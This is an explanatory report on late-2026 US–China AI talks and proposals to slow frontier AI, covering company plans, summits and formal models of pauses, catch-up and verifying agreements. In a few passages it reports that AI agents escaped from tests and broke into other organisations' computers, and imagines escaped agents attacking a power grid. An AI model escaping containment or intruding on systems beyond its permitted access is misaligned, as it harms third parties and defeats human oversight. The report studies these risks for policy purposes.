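While the US government was tightening its control over chips abroad, it was also arranging talks with China about the dangers of AI. Some of the people building AI wanted more than talks and called for pacing, which means deliberately slowing frontier development through a pause or a limit on speed or risk. By early December 2026 the two governments had agreed to exchange views and open a channel for reporting accidents, but neither had promised to slow down.

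### How slowing down became a serious proposal

The US and China were discussing AI before most of the calls for a slowdown. Fudan University (2026) credited Trump's visit to Beijing in May with making AI part of the countries' strategic dialogue, though the specialists in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* were unsure what the new channels would achieve. On 21 July, Reuters reported plans for a dialogue dedicated to AI. Asia Times (2026) found that Chinese commentators distrusted Washington's motives and thought it wanted the talks because it feared losing its lead. They expected it to tighten controls on China anyway, which it did in November.

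In late July more than a thousand employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), and the number later reached 1,386. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing automated AI research, but did not call for a slowdown yet. They explained that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. IFP, an American think tank, later recommended that officials use the dialogue with China to draft joint guidelines on rapid capability growth and to prepare for verification.

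Over the summer, several leading companies disclosed that their AI agents had escaped from tests and got into other organisations' computers. On 8 September the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of racing towards self-improving superintelligence. *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About* (Mok, 2026) traces that month's public argument to Coxon's post, which drew 172 million views. Within days Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay calling for a slower pace. Sam Altman and Elon Musk responded favourably, according to *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026).

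None of this can have prompted the dialogue with China, since Reuters had already reported the plan for it. Proposals to slow AI development reached the government mainly through Congress, where the draft SAFE AI Act would let the government limit how fast AI capabilities grow.

### Amodei's three steps

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for slowing AI development. The first was that AI had begun to speed up its own development (recursive self-improvement), which could outpace people's ability to control the results. The second was the behaviour of OpenAI's agents in July. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a group of agents with similar faults but greater abilities could take over computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

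Amodei had seen little point in the pause that campaigners proposed in 2023, because the models of that time were too weak to reveal much about later dangers. By 2026 he thought that an extra year or two of research on current models could greatly reduce the risk. His plan has three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators, such as METR's staff, much the same access as employees, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this immediately.
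2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. They would need government help, because some of this coordination is legally difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, bearing in mind how hard it is to verify compliance.

In November, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the United States should work with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls". China comes last in the plan, though Amodei says the steps need not happen strictly in order. He rejected a pause, partly because he believes authoritarian states must not build AI first. He also listed five principles for legislation, including a speed limit that would stop AI from completely taking over its own development.

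As with earlier proposals for a freeze, chip controls make this plan easier for Washington to accept and harder for Beijing.

In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, a paper for the research group Forethought, Parrack (2026) develops the argument about chips. Parrack puts the American advantage in AI compute at about nine to one, somewhat more than Epoch AI's estimates imply, and considers it more important than a few months' lead in research, because a country with more compute can run more AI researchers and workers as AI improves. The argument could fail, Parrack says, if China pools its compute while American companies can't, or if the export controls break down.

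Critics attacked Amodei's September essay from both sides. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, thought it conceded too much to Beijing. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agreed that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but objected that Amodei had asserted without demonstrating that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger. A slightly better model doesn't obviously outweigh manufacturing, energy and alliances. The objection matters for pacing because a country that can survive being second for a while can safely slow down more.

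Karpf's complaint was about who should set the pace. Anthropic was ahead of its competitors and preparing to go public, and a leading company can benefit from a rule that slows everyone. Amodei's first step is the best answer to this suspicion, because Anthropic took it without waiting for the others.

### The AI Futures Project's plans

*AI 2040*, by Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, includes China from the beginning. In its scenario, decisive action by the American and Chinese governments delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group presents this "Plan A" as a recommendation, not a forecast. According to Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence* (2026), the group thinks people can delay superintelligence until the world is ready, but can't prevent it for good. Plan A addresses the fear of a rival by making the rival a partner, which requires a deal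 that neither government has offered.

By August the group was suggesting that the United States might start at home and bring in other countries later. Lifland and colleagues described four options:

1. Companies temporarily stop improving their best models. The government could enforce this by making them use all their compute to serve customers.
2. Companies use at least, say, 70% of their compute to serve outside customers and 25% for safety research. They publish nearly all the code and results of the safety work, which makes it hard to pass off capabilities research as safety.
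3. Companies may use a model to automate AI research only if it finished training at least nine months earlier.
4. Outside assessors estimate how much risk each company is creating, and the government sets a maximum, such as a 1% risk of existential catastrophe per month.

They would treat the pause as a stopgap and then choose between the second and third options. Ideally, they would limit risk, because that would reward companies for using safer but less efficient methods. But a risk limit depends on subjective estimates, which an incompetent or malicious government could abuse. The 1% figure is only an example, and a company that stayed at that limit for a year would run a total risk of about 11%.

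The third option shows why policymakers can't ignore China for long when they set a domestic rule. Chinese models were roughly four to seven months behind American ones, so Chinese developers might soon be using better models for their research than the law allowed American companies to use, though they would have far fewer chips to run them on. Lifland and colleagues recommend moving from domestic to international pacing as early as possible.

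In November two members of the group proposed a simpler version of the second option. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, would have companies disclose how they use their compute, have an independent auditor check the figures, and then move compute away from capabilities research. Their illustration looks like this, with rounding keeping the totals slightly below 100%:

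| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Software that screens for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Capabilities research | 64% | 19% |
| Other research, including safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

Customers would get more computing power than before, which might weaken the commercial objection to slowing down. Larsen and Dean expect a stricter cap of 15% to gain about a year, which they want governments to use to work out a lasting international agreement. Audited records of this kind would also help verify such an agreement.

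In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) explains where the group disagrees with Amodei. Lifland believes that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, much longer than the American lead over China, so a domestic slowdown would probably not be enough. Lifland argues that the United States should pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show Beijing that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, Lifland would have American companies resume as slowly as they could without losing, while the government tried to slow China down.

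The proposal's weak point is that the United States would pause before negotiations begin. China might take the pause as a sign of good faith, but it might also prolong the talks to catch up. Because the US lead is only a few months, the United States couldn't wait long to find out what China intended.

### OpenAI's limits and Anthropic's reply

On 30 November, the day Amodei published his second essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. Labs would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits would change over time. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026).

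Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested perplexity as the yardstick. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage and, at each point, gives a probability to every word that might come next. If it gave the four words that actually came next probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4, its perplexity would be

(2 × 4 × 8 × 4)^(1/4) = 256^(1/4) = 4.

A model with a perplexity of four is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely words. Lower perplexity means better prediction, so a limit would set a minimum perplexity for models without further safeguards.

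Jared Kaplan replied on 4 December in Anthropic's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. For example, a company could train a model to predict ordinary text slightly worse while keeping its skill at hacking. Kaplan also warned that the limit would push labs towards more reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks and can make it much more capable without making it better at predicting text.

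An agreement among labs restrains a foreign rival only if the rival's labs join it. One advantage of perplexity is that anyone can measure it on a model whose weights are public, so Americans could check most of the leading Chinese models without Beijing's permission. They could not check the models that Chinese companies kept private, which would matter most in a race.

OpenAI and Anthropic both wanted to slow AI development but disagreed about what to measure. Two weeks earlier, Leicht (2026) had complained in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that nobody knew what pacing would mean in practice. He warned that policymakers would eventually adopt a flawed version if supporters didn't work out the details.

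### The September summit

Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" to exchange views on risks and benefits, and a communication channel for incidents. The Chinese version in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) is nearly the same but uses the term "AI". *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), which quotes both official texts, shows that the White House promised the next exchange "by November", while the Chinese State Council promised it "in November".

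The White House said that both sides had agreed to use Trump's term for AI, "super intelligence". The term's ambiguity is harmless in a dialogue, but in a treaty limiting "super intelligence" it would matter a great deal whether the term covered all AI or only systems far beyond human ability.

Neither announcement defines an incident. Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was also unclear what each side would have to tell the other. Stan (2026) reports in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that American officials had proposed alerts before the summit for incidents that threaten national security. That definition might exclude an accident that harmed only one company.

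A channel could still prevent a dangerous mistake. Suppose an American company's agents escaped from a test and broke into a Chinese electricity network. Beijing might take this for an attack by the US government, and a quick explanation could head off retaliation. But Washington can pass on only what it knows, and the state laws on incident reports give companies days to file them, and require filing with the state rather than the federal government. Beijing would also need a reason to believe the explanation, because a government that had ordered the attack would also call it an accident.

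CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs, though analysts thought the new working groups could keep disputes from escalating. The two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. Xi said AI must develop under human control, while Trump had repeatedly dismissed fears that it could threaten humanity, according to *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026). Beijing later called the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI, The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026) reported.

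The White House quickly set limits on the dialogue. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, wrote that it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Stan adds that the United States had also asked the G20, a group of large economies, not to govern AI.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September, Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Brockman for OpenAI, Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

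The accord calls for four layers of controls and audits. A company monitors its models during training and use, including for dangerous knowledge of biology, chemistry and hacking. An internal team checks that this monitoring works, and an outside auditor checks it again. An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and makes sure the problems get fixed.

The accord is voluntary, so it has no penalties. Kanchwala (2026), in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*, confirms that it creates no legally binding rules. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that companies should police themselves, though the text allows for laws later. The accord also sets no limit on the speed of AI development. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarizes its terms as an instruction to press ahead and stay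 optimistic. Amodei signed the accord but called it only "a start".

The accord might still make companies race less if each became more confident that the others weren't skipping safety work. But the audit reports go to a company's own board, so competitors learn little from them and the Chinese government learns even less. The embedded evaluators Amodei proposed could do more to reassure others, because they would work inside the company all the time and report incidents.

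Within days, Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, as The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported on 2 October. A government can want a hotline but not joint safety work, so his rejection does not necessarily contradict the summit. A hotline helps to contain an accident after it happens, while joint safety work would aim to prevent one and might require the two countries to share research or accept common limits.

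### The Shenzhen meeting

Trump and Xi met again for about an hour on 19 November, at a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the next day that they had agreed that humans should be involved in military decisions that use AI, and had also agreed on other safeguards. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions".

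This goes further than the 2024 statement in Lima, which covered only nuclear weapons, but is vaguer. Bessent referred once to "any military decisions" and another time to major operations. A drone that picks its own target makes a military decision, but few people would call the strike a major operation. Human involvement can also mean very little, as when an officer has a minute to approve a hundred targets. Bessent did not explain how either side would verify compliance.

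China's foreign ministry announced an action plan for "strategic stability" but gave no details or timetable, according to AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026). Neither AsiaOne report mentions a session of the AI dialogue, so it is unclear whether officials met in November as both governments had promised.

### Whether the chip rule hurt the talks

Washington issued its rule on remote access to chips three days before the meeting, and it took effect the day the leaders met. Xi still did not cancel the meeting or refuse to discuss AI, which suggests that chip controls do not make such talks impossible. He met Trump at the airport, which he had not done for any foreign leader since taking power in 2012, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026). If Bessent's account is right, Xi also accepted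 a broader statement on military AI than the one he had made with Biden. Beijing's public summary of the meeting did not mention chip controls.

Together with China's attendance at Bletchley in 2023, this is fairly good evidence that new chip controls don't stop leaders from meeting, but it doesn't show that the controls do no harm. Xi had good reasons to put off complaining, since he was hosting the summit and wanted it to go well, the trade truce was due to expire on 10 January, and he expected to see Trump again in Miami in December. On the day Washington issued the rule, *Qiushi* had also published its essay blaming export controls for a loss of trust.

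Any damage would more likely appear in the technical talks, where outsiders can't easily see it. Shen Weizhong, a former Chinese foreign ministry official, told Reuters that Beijing had learned to keep its promises "step by step". Officials could delay work on the incident channel without announcing anything. If the dialogue missed its November date, the chip rule, the Nvidia scandal and Trump's losses in the midterm elections would all be possible causes.

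There is less reason to think that the rule helped. China had agreed to the dialogue and the channel seven weeks before the rule. It also gave up little by making a general statement about human involvement, so the statement is hard to see as a concession won by pressure. Still, pressure over chips might give Beijing a motive to bargain, and Bessent called the American lead the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

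### The Paris Call and the UN appeal

Other governments and the United Nations called for action on AI safety in November. On 9 November, six countries, including France and Canada, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The signatories promised to have models tested by outsiders "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reported that the text has no deadlines and no common limits on risk.

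The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign the Paris Call. Google and Meta had accepted outside audits in the White House Accord six weeks earlier, so they evidently don't object to audits as such. The Paris Call's alerts could still be useful because OpenAI and Anthropic would send them directly, whereas the US–China channel depends on what each government learns from its companies. But the alerts might not reach any Chinese government official.

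On 23 November the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked countries to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). His appeal is broader than the Paris Call and has a deadline, but it does not yet require any government to act. The deadline is also very short. Diplomats took about three years to negotiate the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, even though the superpowers already shared its main aim.

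China is more likely than the United States to support a UN framework, since it has argued since at least 2024 that the UN should be the main channel for global AI rules. Kratsios ruled out anything resembling global governance two months before Guterres spoke. Other countries could go ahead without the United States, but their framework would leave out the country with most of the world's AI compute.

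## What formal models say about slowing down beside a rival

A government that slows its AI industry needs to know how soon a rival would catch up. If both governments slow down, each also needs to know whether it would notice cheating in time to respond. Researchers can't answer these questions with the 2013 model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, because its teams choose once and then the race ends. They can with some models published in 2026, because those follow the rivals month by month.

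In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models a leading country and a follower. Gan took several key inputs from the AI Futures Project's judgements and assumed most of the rest. The resulting percentages describe one scenario and are not estimates of what will happen.

### How long a halted leader stays ahead

The follower gains ground in two ways. Its own research adds a fixed amount, a, each month. Knowledge diffusion, for example through publications or theft, closes a share δ of whatever gap remains. If the leader stops when the gap is G₀, the gap G changes at the rate

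dG/dt = −(a + δG),

which gives

G(t) = (G₀ + a/δ) × e^(−δt) − a/δ.

The follower catches up when G reaches zero. Solving for that moment gives the catch-up time:

T = ln(1 + u)/δ, where u = δG₀/a.

The number u is the ratio of diffusion to the follower's own research at the moment the leader stops. A follower that had been keeping pace was G₀/(a + δG₀) months behind, so catching up takes (1 + u) × ln(1 + u)/u times that long.

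The AI Futures Project suggested a lead of four to eight months and a catch-up time of about 12 months. If the lead is six months, the catch-up time is twice the lead, which requires u to be about 3.9. That makes δ equal to ln(4.9)/12, or about 13% a month.

The follower takes twelve months to close a 100-point gap, because there is less left to copy as the gap narrows. At first it gains about 13.2 points a month from diffusion and 3.4 from its own research, which would close the gap in six months if that pace held. After six months, about 31 points remain and the follower is gaining only 7.5 a month and slowing.

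Here the 12-month catch-up time is an assumption, and the formula gives the share of the follower's progress that must come from diffusion, or copying. That share is about 80% with a six-month lead, 94% with a four-month lead and 58% with an eight-month lead. Nobody has measured it for China. If Chinese companies rely mainly on their own research, the catch-up time is much closer to the length of the lead.

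### What chip limits and better security add

Gan's full simulation starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed, the leader takes 18 months to get from one point to the other. Compute doubles every six months, but quadrupling it only doubles the speed of research.

The table shows how changes to the follower affect its catch-up time. The last column gives the chance that AI in either country causes a catastrophe, such as a loss of control, if the leader pauses for as long as it can without losing its lead.

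| Change to the follower | Catch-up time (months) | Global risk |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.0 | 29% |
| Research capacity grows half as fast | 13.3 | 24% |
| Own research is 25% slower | 13.5 | 24% |
| Knowledge diffusion is halved | 14.9 | 18% |

Chip controls mainly reduce the follower's own research, while better security at AI companies reduces diffusion. Halving diffusion adds 2.9 months and halving the growth of research capacity adds 1.3, but these cuts aren't the same size, because slower growth leaves the follower's present research untouched. In the simple formula with a six-month lead, cutting either own research or diffusion by 10% adds about 0.6 months. The better policy is then whichever cut is easier to achieve, and the model doesn't estimate how hard either would be.

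The formula can also be used to estimate roughly how chip sales would affect the catch-up time. The 880,000 H200s and similar chips that Washington had licensed by May 2026 would have raised China's compute by about 44% from its level at the end of 2025. With these diminishing returns, Chinese research would speed up by 20% and the catch-up time would fall from 12 months to 10.9. If Washington had licensed all 3.4 million chips that buyers requested, the catch-up time would fall to about 9.2 months. These estimates apply a model of future AI to present chips, so only the rough size of the effect is meaningful.

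### Why companies don't slow down alone

A leader can use this time only if its own companies slow down. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three companies that compete for a commercial prize and share the risk of a catastrophe. Each chooses how much of its compute to devote to making its AI models more capable.

Racing companies spend 50% on this research and finish in 18 months, with a 75% risk of catastrophe. A common rule that maximised their combined payoff would limit this spending to 0.06%, and they would then finish in 69 months, with a 6% risk.

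The gap arises because a racing company needs a larger cut in risk to justify waiting. Under a common rule, companies wait another month if doing so cuts the cumulative risk by at least 0.25%, the monthly discount rate. A racing company bears only a third of the risk that its own speed adds, so it requires a cut three times as large, or 0.75%. Waiting would also set it back in the contest for the prize, which raises the required cut by another 7.5 percentage points, to about 8.3%.

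The 18 months reflect an assumption rather than a finding, because Gan set the strength of the contest so that the companies would choose to spend 50% on research. The more informative result is that impatience and shared risk alone could not make them go that fast.

If only one company adopts the 0.06% share, it achieves only about a quarter of the risk reduction that the common rule does. Its rivals cut their shares only from 50% to 35%, and the risk falls to 57%. The White House Accord sets no speed limit, so it doesn't slow the race in this model. If its audits led every company to raise safety research from 5% of compute to 25%, the risk would fall to 54%, but the companies would also raise their capabilities research to 75%.

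More companies make the race faster, with two taking about 28 months and four taking less than 15. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (2026), by Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, takes a different approach and, according to Gan's summary, finds that splitting a fixed pool of resources among more companies shifts those resources towards speed. Both results favour a few large developers on safety grounds, but neither accounts for the danger of concentrating power.

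In the model, if every company published its research immediately, none could get ahead, and they would all slow to the pace a common rule would set. But foreign rivals could read the research too, which could shorten the country's lead. In the simple catch-up formula, doubling diffusion cuts the catch-up time from 12 months to about 8.

### Domestic rules when the rival races on

A rule that suits companies can fail once there is a foreign rival. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, if the leader's companies adopted the 0.06% share of compute for capabilities research, the follower would overtake them after 13.6 months. They would need a share of at least 0.85% to stay ahead until the end. The best share that keeps the lead is 2.5%, which leaves a global risk of 57%.

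Gan also tests rules much like those that Lifland and colleagues proposed in August 2026. Under one of them, a risk ceiling, the leader slows just enough to stay below a monthly risk limit and moves the compute it saves into safety research. When the leader is considered alone, its risk falls from 75% to 65%. But if the follower keeps racing, the global risk rises from 80% to 97%.

The ceiling has this effect because it slows the leader late, when models are most capable and most dangerous. The follower catches up at that point, with weaker safety research. The follower then accounts for 47 points of the global risk, compared with 13 when both countries race at full speed. Limiting companies to older models for their research causes a milder version of the same problem.

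These results assume that the first country to finish developing its AI ends the danger for both, perhaps by using that AI to defend everyone. In Gan's other version, each country remains dangerous until it finishes its own development.

| Leader's policy while the follower races | Global risk if the first to finish ends the danger | Global risk if the danger lasts until both finish |
|---|---|---|
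| Full speed | 80% | 99% |
| Risk ceiling | 97% | 99% |
| Research only with older models | 87% | 97% |
| 5% of compute on capabilities, 25% on safety | 41% | 86% |
| 12-month pause with safety research | 29% | 94% |

The ceiling makes almost no difference under the second end condition, so the warning that it raises global risk holds only under the first. Fixed shares of compute do fairly well under both, because they spread the delay over the whole period. This favours the second of Lifland and colleagues' options over the risk limit they would ideally prefer, at least while China is racing.

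Under the second condition, safety progress in the follower's country greatly reduces the risk. If the follower learned about safety as fast as the leader normally does, the risk after a 12-month pause by the leader would be 62% instead of 94%. If the follower kept its slower programme but adopted half of the leader's safety progress, the risk would be 47%. A country that expects its rival to finish eventually therefore has a selfish reason to share safety research.

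### Why time to answer cheating runs out

If both countries stop capabilities research and continue safety research, neither falls behind. A joint pause of 24 months cuts the global risk to 7% under the first end condition and 79% under the second. But either country might secretly resume capabilities research during the pause.

Compute keeps growing during the pause because companies still buy chips to serve customers. A secret project that starts later therefore has more chips and reaches the leader's frozen level sooner, even though the visible gap hasn't changed. The follower needs 12 months to catch up if it starts when the pause begins, 8.6 months if it starts a year later and 5.7 months if it starts two years later. Inspectors who take ten months to find a secret project would therefore find it in time if it started when the pause began, but not if it started a year later.

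Gan then asks how much monitoring an agreement needs and whether both countries would pay for it. A country gets 2.5 if both pause, 1.0 if both race and 3.2 if it cheats successfully. If inspectors find a secret project at an average rate of m times a month, they will catch it within w months with probability 1 − e^(−mw). The other country then resumes its research, and the cheat gets only 1.0. Keeping the agreement is at least as good as cheating if

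2.5 ≥ 3.2 × e^(−mw) + 1.0 × (1 − e^(−mw)),

which means that mw must be at least ln(2.2/1.5), or 0.383. If the available time w is halved, the countries need twice as much monitoring.

Before monitoring is counted, the agreement is worth 1.5 more to each country than racing. Monitoring at rate m subtracts 27m from that, so the countries will accept a rate of at most 1.5/27, or 0.0556. At that rate, monitoring deters cheating only if w is at least 0.383/0.0556, or 6.9 months. The follower's catch-up time falls below 6.9 months at month 18.9. From then on, enough monitoring to deter cheating would leave each country worse off than racing.

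That date depends heavily on the inputs. Halving the cost of monitoring lets the agreement last until month 31.8, while doubling it prevents the agreement from starting. The limit falls to month 10.9 if the leader needs two months to restart its research, and also if compute doubles every three months instead of six. A verified promise that the follower will match the leader's safety research extends the limit to month 25.5, because it makes the agreement more valuable. Plan A's five-year pause is longer than any of these limits.

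The standard of deterrence is also low. At the minimum rate of monitoring, inspectors catch only 32% of cheats in time. That makes cheating unprofitable on average, but few governments would rely on it for their security. Catching 90% would take six times as much monitoring, which even at the start of the pause would cost more than three times what cooperation is worth to each country.

### Nearly equal rivals

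A follower slows down as it approaches the leader if it depends on copying, but not if it depends on its own research. A follower that relied only on its own research and had as much compute as the leader would close a six-month gap in 4.4 months instead of 12. Deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring, more than the countries would pay for in the main example. If monitoring cost half as much, the countries would need only 3.45 months to respond, so an agreement could at least begin.

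If both countries have equally capable AI, any secret progress immediately puts the country that cheats ahead. How long the agreement can last then depends on how large a lead would be decisive. It can last until month 12.4 if a decisive lead is worth 12 months of full-speed progress, but it can't start if six months' worth is enough.

The two countries may therefore find it easier to monitor an agreement while China is still well behind in compute, which is also when China has the most reason to distrust a freeze.

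### Chip controls could help or hurt an agreement

Chip controls slow the growth of the follower's compute, which gives the leader more time to respond to cheating and makes that time shrink more slowly. On this reasoning, a government that wants an agreement should keep the controls. But the model holds each country's payoffs and the cost of monitoring fixed, and chip controls could change both.

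In Gan's main example, each country expects half of the control over the future if both race. In a variation where the leader expects 55%, the follower gains less from cooperation and has more reason to cheat, so the limit falls from month 18.9 to month 10.8. At 60%, it falls to month 2.9. Gan doesn't link these shares to the size of the lead, but controls strong enough to slow China would probably also improve America's expected position in a race.

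The model has no term for trust, so it leaves out the further harm that damaged relations could do. Its monitoring cost covers money and effort but not the security risk of letting a rival's inspectors into data centres. A government that resented the controls might admit fewer inspectors or hide more from them, and each discovery would then take more money and effort.

A little obstruction might cancel the benefit. A country's response time rises in proportion to the cost of monitoring, so near the limit of 6.9 months, a 19% increase in that cost would use up an extra 1.3 months. China's willingness to attend summits doesn't show that it would open its data centres to inspection, which is a much bigger step for a government.

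### When a pause serves a country's own interest

Roussel and colleagues ask how bad a loss of control would have to be for a moratorium to be in a state's own interest. In their model, a state can race, with a 15% risk of catastrophe if it wins, or take full precautions, which they call a pause. A state that pauses can still eventually win. A safe win is worth 1 and a catastrophe is a loss of C.

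In their main case, the winner takes everything and a small advantage in capability matters a lot. If q is the rival's chance of winning when both make the same choice, their formulas reduce to these conditions:

- pause beside a pausing rival if C is at least 5.18q − 1;
- pause beside a racing rival if C is at least 19.7q − 1.

For equal rivals, q is 0.5 and the two thresholds are about 1.6 and 8.9. Below 1.6 both race, and above 8.9 both pause whatever they expect of each other. In between, each pauses only if it trusts the other to pause, which is the trust dilemma Katzke and Futerman described.

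When rivals are unequal, a leader with an 88% chance of winning will pause beside a racing rival once C reaches about 1.4, but the follower won't pause, even beside a pausing leader, until C reaches about 3.6. At C = 2, equal rivals could agree to pause, but in an unequal pair the leader would pause and the follower would race. Chip controls that widened the gap could therefore prevent a joint pause. At C = 5, the wider gap would help, because both unequal rivals would pause, while equal ones would still need to trust each other to do so.

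The follower behaves much like the laggards in *Safety Not Guaranteed* that gamble. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) adds some experimental support, but the experiment's race was short and simple, and the result came from exploratory analysis rather than a planned test.

Roussel and colleagues believe the perceived harm of losing control is rising, and cite polls, open letters and the first safety summits. A Future of Life Institute poll found that 64% of Americans oppose developing superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe. The poll shows public concern, but not whether a government would value avoiding a catastrophe 1.5 times or 5 times as much as a safe victory.

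### Seeing what the rival is doing

Two papers by the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh examine how much each side can observe. Both are about companies, though Fudenberg and Koh think the results might apply to the United States and China.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, let two companies speed up, slow down or pause at any time. Safety knowledge grows at a rate g, measured as a fraction of the fastest possible pace of development. When AI gets ahead of safety, both companies face a disaster risk λ. A company's own progress raises its profits at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at rate β. If λ is constant, the results are:

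| Level of risk | What is stable |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Only racing |
| Between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α | Racing or pacing |
| Above (1 − g)α | Pacing, but not a permanent race |

With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the limits are 0.5 and 1. If safety research speeds up so that g = 0.9, they fall to 0.1 and 0.2. A risk of 0.3, which previously led to a race, would then support pacing. *Safety Not Guaranteed* found that safety advances could make states more reckless, but in that model the advances made an attempt at deployment less dangerous. Here, faster safety research reduces the progress a company gives up by waiting for safety.

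Restraint is harder when rivals can't see each other's progress. If rivals see a model only when its developer releases it six months later, the developer can race secretly in the meantime. With g = 0.5, it gains a lead equal to three months of full-speed development before anyone can respond. At intermediate levels of risk, pacing can last only if this delay is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest embedded evaluators, such as METR's staff, as a remedy. For this to work between countries, both governments would have to trust the evaluators.

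Faster detection isn't always better, however. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) assumes that stopping is permanent and that each company suspects its rival might never stop. If both plan to stop on the same day, each is tempted to continue until it has proof that the other has stopped. Quick detection strengthens this temptation because it shortens the wait for proof.

In one example, each company sees only about an 8% chance that its rival is the kind that would ever stop. If we take the discount rate to be 10% a year, an immediate joint stop can hold when news of a stop takes more than about 2.3 years to arrive. If the delay is between about seven months and 2.3 years, both companies wait for proof and race until disaster. Stopping first and relying on the other to follow is worthwhile only when the average delay is below about seven months.

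Better monitoring never has this drawback in Gan's agreement, because a country that catches its rival cheating can resume its research. A treaty with a clear right to restart would therefore be less vulnerable to this problem than a promise to stop for good.

### Changing the assumptions

The shrinking response time holds in most of Gan's tests, but the month 18.9 result is much less robust. Doubling the full-speed development period to 36 months barely changes it, to month 19.1. The assumed risks have a larger effect. The agreement example assumes a 40% chance of catastrophe if both countries race, compared with 80% in the simulation. With the simulation's risks, a race is at first so dangerous that the leader would rather tolerate cheating than restart, so its threat to restart isn't believable. Safety research during the pause eventually makes the threat believable, but the agreement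 works only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

The AI Futures Project's starting figure of 75% risk from full-speed development is high. If the risk is 25%, the threat to restart development is believable immediately, but the countries gain less by cooperating, so the agreement becomes too expensive after about three days. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to month 5.3.

Whether cheating succeeds also depends on what counts as winning. A follower that secretly passed the leader's frozen level would slow down, because it could no longer draw on new ideas from a more advanced rival. In the simulation, the leader restarts on schedule after 36 months and still finishes first, at month 39.6. Cheating is therefore decisive only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, perhaps because the follower could use it for an attack.

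The result that racing companies go faster than a common rule would allow is more robust. Gan finds it with a 36-month development period and with a 25% risk, although the lower risk shrinks the difference in catastrophe risk between racing and the common rule from 69 percentage points to 21. Competition for the prize accounts for about 65% of the difference on average with a 75% risk, but 44% with a 25% risk, because companies' failure to count the danger they impose on one another then matters more.

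Both of Gan's papers also assume that compute keeps growing at a set rate whatever governments do. An agreement could limit how many AI chips each country adds. If neither country's compute grew during a pause, a secret project would have no more chips in the second year than in the first, and the time available to respond to cheating would stop shrinking. The two governments would have to count chips as well as watch what companies do with them, and companies would have fewer new chips to serve customers.
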